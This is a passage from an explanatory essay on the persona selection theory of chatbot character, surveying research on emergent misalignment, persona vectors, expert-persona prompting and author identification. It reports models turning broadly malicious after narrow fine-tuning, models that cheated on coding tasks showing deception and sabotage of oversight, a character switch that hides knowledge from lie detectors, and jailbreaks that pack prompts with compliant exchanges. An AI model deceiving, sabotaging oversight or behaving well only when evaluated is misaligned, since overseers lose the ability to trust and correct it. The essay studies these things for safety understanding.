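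This doesn't contradict the talkie result, because a model that had never seen a program had no programming ability for fine-tuning to wrap. But it suggests testing whether removing a few weights from the fine-tuned talkie would destroy its ability to repair software while leaving its prose intact. If it did, the new skill would have to be either very compact or mostly a new use of old abilities.

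Ciphers fall between these two cases, because a model may know a cipher and be able to reason without being able to reason in that cipher. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2025) found that models could accurately translate lesser-known ciphers into English but reasoned much less accurately when they had to write their reasoning in them, and that accuracy improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning only selected existing abilities, a few examples should have been enough to combine these two. Models also reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining text, which suggests that they had to practise the combination itself.

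## The persona selection model

The origin of a model's character is harder to establish than its ability to repair software or read a cipher, which can be tested with questions that have right answers. A chatbot's patience, caution and sense of humour might come from the people and fictional machines in its pretraining text, or from post-training. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic argued that these traits come mainly from pretraining, a theory they called the persona selection model.

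### Training examples as evidence about the Assistant

According to the persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining. When a base model continues a transcript in which one speaker is the Assistant, it could portray that speaker as helpful, rude or manipulative, each with some probability. Post-training acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Training the network to answer input x with output y makes the kinds of Assistant who would answer that way more probable and the other kinds less so. Anthropic recommends predicting a finished assistant's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do, given the character that the network has learned to simulate.

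Training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so the conversation can shift that distribution further. People sometimes get past safety training by filling the prompt with exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. According to Anthropic, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

Anthropic leaves the exact meaning of "persona" open. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but they respond consistently to each kind of situation. The Assistant need not match any single speaker in the pretraining text. Post-training may assemble it from fragments of many speakers, in which case it inherits the values in those fragments.

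The theory is compatible with post-training adding capabilities, so it could be right about character even if reinforcement learning had created every skill in the experiments on invented functions and grammars. Anthropic doesn't claim that a network always stays in character, or that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI system does.

The theory also doesn't require the network to play the Assistant well. Chatbots that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make. Anthropic attributes such mistakes to the network's limits, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may give a fictional chemist the wrong figure. The character should know the answer but the network can't supply it, which is the reverse of the story about Pat and the vacuum chamber, where the network could do better than the character.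 The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a supporter can blame almost any strange behaviour on the network playing the character badly.

### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Much of the evidence comes from narrow training that changes a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 pre-registered ones.

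Anthropic's explanation is that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write the training answers. Someone who slips a security hole into a program without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and such a person would also answer other questions badly. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Developers now use this effect deliberately in inoculation prompting, where they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. Anthropic compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting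 instead of bullying.

The effect of the request doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the code and sampled 400 answers from each fine-tuned copy. The copies trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment was weak in this model, so the comparison may not have been sensitive enough to detect the effect.

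Training on harmless material can also change a model's apparent identity. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying there were 38 American states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil one of the first film when the prompt set the year as 1984, when that film takes place. The fine-tuning examples didn't include the number of states or the evil Terminator's behaviour, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about the period and the films in pretraining.

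Training a model on descriptions of a character can have the same effect as training it on examples of the character's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training contained no demonstration of Pangolin doing so. Another team found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

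Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

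They also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model again became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning could have taught the model how a malicious character writes, but reinforcement learning gave it only a numerical score for its own answers. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. They also found that, after training on insecure code, fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

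The form of the training text also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. This is compatible with persona selection, since answers in the Assistant's turn are evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that a stranger's posts are not. But the result also limits the theory, because training on text by unpleasant people is evidently not enough to make the Assistant like them.

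### Predictions made after the fact

A critic commenting on Anthropic's post objected that Anthropic could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm. If training on insecure code had left the model's values unchanged, Anthropic could have said that the model had correctly inferred a well-meaning but careless programmer. The critic argued that surprising predictions would be much better evidence than explanations of known results.

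One of the post's authors replied that the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that in about a sixth of the examples, the code gives every user of the computer full access to a file for no reason. The model completes only a few lines of each program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. The author would not have counted a null result as strong evidence against the theory, but thought it would be absurd to count it as evidence in favour. The theory predicts that the training will make malicious behaviour more common, even if it remains rare. The author added that emergent misalignment had helped persuade many researchers of the persona view in the first place. The critic accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

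A calculation supports the reply on base rates. Suppose careless programmers are 1,000 times as common as malicious ones, but careless programmers write insecure code in half of their answers and malicious ones in all of them. Each insecure example then doubles the odds that the programmer is malicious. Ten examples bring the odds to about even, and 20 bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of malice, so after 6,000 examples the rarity of malicious programmers would hardly matter.

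However, if fine-tuning literally updated probabilities as in this calculation, the network would end up practically certain that the Assistant was malicious. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of the registered questions. Either fine-tuning moves the network much less than Bayes' rule would, or it selects a character that is only occasionally malicious. The theory predicts the direction of the change but, without further assumptions, gives little indication of its size.

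### Character traits inside the network

Measuring a network's internal activity is a more demanding test of the theory. If post-training selects from existing characters, the network should represent the Assistant's traits the same way it represents other characters' traits, and it should do so even before post-training.

Wang and colleagues looked for such traits with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activity. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, which they called the toxic persona feature, responds in pretraining text to quotations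 from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

These experiments show that the feature influences behaviour, and it responds to villains' speech, which links it to pretraining. But an autoencoder trained on pretraining text can describe a change only in terms of features found in that text, so it would miss an entirely new mechanism that fine-tuning created. Anthropic acknowledges a similar bias in this kind of research generally, since features that a network reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

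A simpler method is to compare a model's average activity when it displays a trait with its activity when it displays the opposite. The difference is a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activity makes the trait stronger. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still strengthened the same traits when added to the finished assistant.

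Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these directions come from pretraining and that post-training mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The traits emerged at different times. Evil had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction, so pretraining continues to refine traits long after they first appear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that emotions are as easy to detect in base models' activity as in instruction-tuned models'.

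The Assistant is a combination of traits, so finding the separate traits in a base model doesn't show that the model represents anything like the whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan, and answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the network's activity for each role and calculated the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

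Repeating the analysis on the base model of Gemma 2 27B gave nearly identical directions. In this comparison, the base model processed answers that the instruction-tuned version had written. The result therefore shows that a base model distinguishes these characters in nearly the same way when it processes their answers, but not how reliably it could write as them. Adding the Assistant direction to a base model's activity mainly made it write as helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches.

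Lu and colleagues also found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the model's activity away from the Assistant end, and its answers sometimes became harmful or bizarre. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but only loosely tethers it there. This drift is easier to explain if the other characters are still available than if post-training has replaced them.

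Most features found in base models survive post-training. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its assistant version, and in one study that Anthropic cites, under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. These new features often concerned refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that separate turns in a conversation. A small share of features can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the refusal features do. Post-training may also connect old features in new ways, which learning to combine familiar steps might require, and a count of new features would not detect this.

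### Removing a character during training

Nadaf's main experiment tested whether emergent misalignment depends on a representation of character or is merely a side effect of training on bad answers. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the network's activity came from the description. For each of four subject areas, he summarised this difference with four directions in the network's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions from different subject areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

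He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

The second result, from adding the directions to an untouched model, is better evidence for persona selection. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented broad misalignment only because the training failed. Adding them avoids that problem and shows that the model could already produce the behaviour. But Nadaf took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they could have come from its earlier post-training. The vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced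 through pretraining make an origin in pretraining plausible, although they come from a different model.

### How far a new character spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that how badly a model behaves after training on bad examples depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. If the training simply replaced the Assistant with a villain, the model should behave badly wherever a villain would. For 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity lay from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Emergent misalignment fell by about half when they changed the format of the training data, for instance from advice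 to code, but kept the content the same.

They then used a broader set of prompts to compare models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models that had been given an evil character in the prompt or eight examples of evil answers.

| Source of bad behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
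| Evil character in the prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. The fine-tuned models behave consistently, but the average for the evil prompt hides large differences between models. Prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly the same correlation in Olmo but opposite correlations in Gemma. The researchers also averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best correlation, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker.

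Anthropic's theory doesn't require a general switch, since it allows the Assistant to vary with context. An example of bad medical advice could be stronger evidence about how the Assistant gives advice than about how it translates. But the theory doesn't predict how narrowly the network will generalize from such an example. Li and colleagues' distance measure at least gives a numerical prediction before training starts.

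In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of personas but add a structure that could explain such limits. They propose that a default persona influences the model in every context, while local personas belong to particular prompts. A trained behaviour should therefore spread widely if training changes the default persona, but stay with its prompt if training changes a local one. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation), which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

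The further a model's internal representation of a prompt was from the default before training, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. To test whether this distance caused the confinement, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under the same prompt. Sycophancy was then 5.6 points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26.0 points when the first step was skipped.

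Fine-tuning may also damage a network's ability to play different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four large models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. The characters also answered repeated questions less consistently.

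Fine-tuning in general caused much of this effect. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose the extremes in 48 per cent of its answers, and consistency fell by an average of 60 per cent across the four models, compared with 75 per cent after training on insecure code. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably decline. In these experiments, training selected a different character and also made the characters cruder and less stable.

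### Preferences outside the Assistant's turn

If only the Assistant has preferences, they should have no effect when the network writes someone else's words. Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with unfinished messages from a human user. In one, the user says that a coin flip will decide between a probability problem, which Claude likes, and a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The message breaks off just before the result. The model completed it with the result that selected the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time.

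The researchers paired each of five tasks Claude prefers with each of five it avoids, then swapped heads and tails, which gave 50 versions of the coin-flip test. The post-trained model systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would want. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent, so the preference came from post-training. Claude also changes the subject when continuing a document that begins as instructions for making anthrax, even though the document contains no conversation.

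These results count against the idea that a post-trained network is still a pure predictor, now predicting one particular speaker. A pure predictor would give a fair coin even odds regardless of which task the Assistant prefers. But in many other cases, post-trained models behave like base models outside a conversation. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file.

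### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Anthropic describes a range of views about what, besides the Assistant's character, might direct a model's behaviour. At one extreme is the view that the network is an agent with its own alien goals, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. A popular internet image depicts the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, a developer could understand the Assistant perfectly and still not foresee when the network would stop playing it.

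At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. Any goals belong to the Assistant, not the network running it. Post-training may change the network in small ways, such as adding a filter for sexual content, without giving it goals. If this view is right, a developer who gives the Assistant good intentions has solved most of the alignment problem.

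The router view lies between these, and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch personalities. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though no character in it does. The router could also conceal knowledge by choosing a character who lacks it. Unlike a shoggoth, a router would probably be crude, and its apparent goal would follow fairly predictably from its training.

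The coin flips don't settle which view is right. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character the network writes, which would fit the operating system view. Anthropic mentions a further possibility, that the network has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.

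Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences that might belong to the network itself. They found a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activity that predicted which of two tasks the Assistant would choose. Adding this direction to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other moved the probability of choosing the first from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. When the model played an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the same direction, the reverse of the pattern for the Assistant. The network therefore seems to represent different characters' preferences in partly the same way.

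If a single agent were playing all the characters, one might expect measurements from different characters to converge on that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such convergence. Shared machinery that takes its preferences from the current character fits the operating system view better than the shoggoth view. But the study looked at seven characters choosing between ordinary tasks, so it could have missed a hidden agent whose goals seldom affected such choices.

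### What more reinforcement learning might change

The more developers spend on reinforcement learning, the less certain it is that post-training adds little to what pretraining taught. But Anthropic has a second reason to expect the Assistant's character to explain most of a model's behaviour: reusing characters is an easy way to fit the training data. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful and knowledgeable person could. A network that can already simulate such people only has to adapt that ability, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

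This second reason could still hold after much longer training, if the tasks still suit a human-like character. Each generation of chatbots also adds text to the web that the next can be trained on. Later base models may therefore contain a more detailed AI character for post-training to build on, even if that character doesn't resemble any human.

A commenter on Anthropic's post expected large-scale reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant instead of replacing it. Training for success at long tasks might leave the character committed to honesty but gradually loosen its standard of honesty, until it no longer considered convenient but misleading wording dishonest. The resulting character would have developed from a persona but would not resemble any in the pretraining text. A co-author replied that such a corrupted character is hard to distinguish from a separate agent, because either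 could seek power or behave well only during evaluations.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding o3-mini for bad advice produced a broadly malicious model that sometimes named its new persona. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. These models would have passed a test that looked only for a malicious persona.

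## Whether the assistant can use what the predictor can do

If the Assistant is a character from the pretraining text, playing that character could limit its abilities as well as its manners. The argument is that pretraining teaches a network to predict what people write, so it uses its abilities to portray characters, and post-training selects one of them. A character shows only what it would plausibly know or do, as when Pat got the falling leaf wrong although the network had the physics right. On this argument, the assistant also stays near the level of the best humans in the text, because people wrote it.

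Taken literally, the selection view implies that an assistant performs only as well as its character plausibly would or its network can, whichever is worse. A better network therefore helps only until the character becomes the limit. Anthropic does not argue for this ceiling, since its persona selection model allows post-training to add capabilities.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

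Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a much-discussed post by an AI risk researcher, argues that training a network to predict text doesn't limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote that text. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as 3,127, 53, 59. The writer only had to pick 53 and 59 and multiply them, but a network reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 3,127 to predict what comes next. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but factoring the product is vastly harder.

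Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. Researchers only have to run their experiment and report the result, but a network would have to predict the result without running the experiment. Someone can invent a string of nonsense words without any skill, but a predictor would need an extraordinarily detailed picture of that person to give the last word a probability of 20 per cent. Its loss on that word would be only 2.3 bits, compared with almost 16 bits for a predictor that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

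The same applies to human error. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone so accurately that she makes exactly his mistakes. She is less error-prone than he is, because she has to work out which mistakes he would make.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do. Several commenters accepted that better-than-human inference keeps lowering the loss, but argued that a harder task doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar kind of thinking. One commenter objected that the examples describe the training task, which leaves open whether the finished network is best called a predictor or a simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against a similar confusion between the training task and the system it produces. It argues that a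 person merely predicts sense data in the same sense that a language model merely predicts tokens.

An incentive to learn an ability also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Yudkowsky says that GPT models won't factor large numbers. The incentive can also be tiny. If one token in a million depends on some superhuman inference, and getting it right reduces the loss on that token by 10 bits, the average loss falls by only a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. The post therefore removes one reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level a real network gets. Even if all of a network's abilities serve to simulate characters, simulating a character can take more ability than the character has.

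### People against models at guessing the next token

Language models had passed humans at next-token prediction by 2022. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read random web text one token at a time and guess each token before seeing it. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time on average, over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, also beat every participant.

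Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Tokens that are only parts of words may have disadvantaged people, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people gave odds on which of two candidate tokens came next. Shlegeris and colleagues used the odds to estimate a human loss, and small models again did better.

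GPT-Neo-125M would have made a poor assistant, however, so a network can beat people at prediction through abilities that do little for question answering or programming. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) trace the advantage to memory. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A network that has read where Elvis Presley was born will predict "Tupelo" where most readers would hesitate. It can also recall a name exactly from thousands of words earlier in the text.

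Better language models used to be better at predicting how long people take to read each word, but since about 2022 they have been worse at it, partly because newer models predict proper names much better than readers do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' lead over humans may come from wider general knowledge, and that the models could still be poor at planning. These comparisons are strong evidence that networks exceed any person in breadth and recall, but weak evidence about reasoning.

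### Three kinds of ability

Whether the assistant can use such abilities depends on what post-training does. Under pure persona selection, fine-tuning changes only which character the network simulates. Elicitation could go further by connecting any computation already in the network to the assistant's answers, even one that no character has displayed, but it would not add new computations. Capability creation would also build abilities that the base model lacked.

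| Ability | Pure persona selection | Elicitation not limited to existing personas | Capability creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some character displays it: long multiplication | Available, as far as the network can calculate | Available, with fewer slips than the characters make | Available, and training can extend it to longer numbers |
| Prediction uses it but characters rarely display it: inferring an author from style | Mostly hidden | Available after a suitable prompt or a little training | Available, and practice can improve it |
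| No text demonstrates it: a new proof | Out of reach, unless the network can simulate a better mathematician than any it has read | In reach if a feasible search can combine steps the base model can take | In reach if training can supply the missing steps |

Many characters can do long multiplication. Under pure persona selection, choosing a careful arithmetic teacher lets the assistant multiply as well as the network can, except where such a teacher would make a mistake. Broader elicitation can remove those mistakes too, because the network may compute the right answer even when it predicts that the teacher will get it wrong. If training can create capabilities, a developer could reward correct answers on gradually longer numbers until the model can multiply numbers that its base model could not.

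Inferring an author is different because people seldom write down guesses about who wrote an unsigned paragraph. The network still has to estimate the author to predict well, as in the encyclopedia example. Under pure persona selection, the assistant would answer like a well-read person, recognising a few famous stylists and otherwise admitting ignorance. On the broader view of elicitation, the network already computes the estimate, and a prompt or light training could get the assistant to report it. Capability creation is compatible with this, but also implies that rewarding the model for correct names could make the estimate more accurate than prediction required.

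A proof that nobody has found appears in no document, so the network never had to predict it during pretraining. The strict form of pure persona selection implies that the model can't produce such a proof, because a character can do only what its authors could do. A looser form allows the network to extrapolate to a mathematician better than any real one, much as novelists write detectives cleverer than themselves, although novelists also invent the crimes their detectives solve. Elicitation can produce the proof only if the base model can already take each step and a search can join the steps within a realistic budget. Otherwise, training would have to create what is missing, as reinforcement learning did with the grammar shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed.

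An assistant's skill at multiplication is therefore not evidence for either view. An assistant that identifies authors much better than people can is evidence against pure persona selection. But we can't use the table to distinguish elicitation from creation without testing the base model, which raises the dispute over pass@k again.

### How a change of character can hide knowledge

Anthropic gives an example of a network with knowledge that the assistant never shows. A base model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

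The network could learn to write a version of Alice who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened in 2024, so no character is lying. But the user gets a false impression of what information the system contains, because the results are still in the weights.

A question that doesn't trigger the switch might bring them out. For example, if the network is asked for a swimmer's biography, it might continue as Alice and mention a medal from 2024. A detector that looks for lying characters could miss the switch, since Bob is sincere. One commenter on Anthropic's post suggested testing this by training a detector on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also catches a change of character.

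The Alice and Bob example shows how a character can limit the assistant more than the predictor does, as the ceiling argument requires. But the developer in that example rewarded ignorance. Developers usually reward correct answers, so if Alice answers more questions correctly than Bob, training will favour Alice. Training should also disfavour any other character whose plausible ignorance lowers its score, at least on subjects the training covers. Abilities that nobody thought to train or ask for are more likely to stay hidden.

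### Naming an author from one text

Author identification was an ability of this kind until recently. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage from the start of a political column. It named her as the most likely author without web search or information about her account. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report and of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. For a fantasy novel, it needed a passage of about 500 words.

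*Claude knows who you are* (2026), by a much less prominent writer, reports the same result and adds that Claude denies knowing who he is. The denial isn't good evidence for the story of Alice and Bob, although it seems to fit. Claude made it in a separate conversation, before it had any of his writing to judge by, so the denial may have been true.

Claude did not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, it guessed two other members of the same chat group, including Piper. A reader suggested that the model might favour her name because its training text included her earlier experiments with such guessing games.

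A much larger study makes that explanation unlikely for the ability in general. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a single text and asked who wrote it. The assistants had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. On texts published after its training data ended, it named the reviewer for 78 per cent of peer reviews from *Nature* journals and the username for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

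A well-read human character would not plausibly do this. An editor might recognise some colleagues' reviews, but nobody knows the styles of thousands of reviewers and Reddit users. A defender of pure persona selection could reply that the Assistant is an AI character, and science fiction readers expect AI characters to do remarkable things. But that reply gives up the claim that the assistant is limited to human abilities, because if every feat is plausible for the character, only the network's ability limits the assistant.

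Desai and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 only each author's name and asked how well it knew them. It identified 92 per cent of stories by authors it said it knew well, and less than 2 per cent of texts by authors it said it didn't know at all, so its memory of each style probably comes from pretraining. Reasoning helped most with people the model knew slightly. For Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent, while for very familiar users it made almost no difference (88 and 89 per cent). Developers train models to reason at length mainly in post-training, so post-training seems to improve access to what pretraining stored.

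The assistant's explanations of how it identifies people may be less reliable than its answers. Claude told Piper that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. She thinks the models detect tiny habits of style and then make up reasoning like a human detective's. If so, the network makes an inference that no character would make, and the Assistant gives an explanation that fits its character. However, Desai and colleagues found that when different models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which is an easier question, their explanations mostly cited the same evidence and agreed with earlier research on AI writing.

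### Telling an assistant to be an expert

If an assistant's character limits it, giving it a more expert character should make it more accurate. Users began trying this soon after ChatGPT's release, with prompts such as "You are an expert in math". In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with objectively correct answers. The prompt helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

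The gains were small. Each additional level of education in the prompt raised the model's score by 0.7 percentage points on average, and each step towards a narrower speciality raised it by 0.8. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could matter far more, lowering the score by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical effect, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among twelve names or six colours. Still, a model whose score depends so much on such details isn't simply working out what its character would know.

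Other experiments found that expert prompts reduce accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert description and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. When told to be a mathematics expert, the same model counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

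Expert personas improved scores for writing and extracting information. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that models refused from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what instruction tuning taught, such as format and tone, but interferes with the recall of facts from pretraining.

Newer models show a similar mixture. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the chatbot a role, and ran each task with and without the role. On a score for expert depth, the largest Qwen model gained 19 points and GPT-5.4 gained 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve, and its score for factual correctness fell by 5. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit instructions, such as those about length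 and format. Another language model graded expert depth, and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) warns that such judges may favour long answers and professional vocabulary. That paper concludes that persona prompts mainly reshape answers and do not broadly improve capability.

These results don't refute the idea that a character limits the assistant. Post-training has already made the Assistant a knowledgeable expert, so a prompt that calls it an expert adds little information. Prompts that assign a less capable character are more informative. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models they tested rose with the character's stated level of education in roughly half to nine tenths of the question sets, which suggests that a character can lower a model's performance. The studies found no way to raise a post-trained model's performance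 well above its normal level by naming a more capable character.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A network can outperform every character it can simulate without anyone describing a better one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. When the researchers sampled moves at a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at about a 1500 level.

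The low temperature was essential. A model that has learned its data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the k players would give it. If R is the average quality of a player's moves in the positions that occur, then

R(model) = (1/k) · [ R(player 1) + … + R(player k) ]

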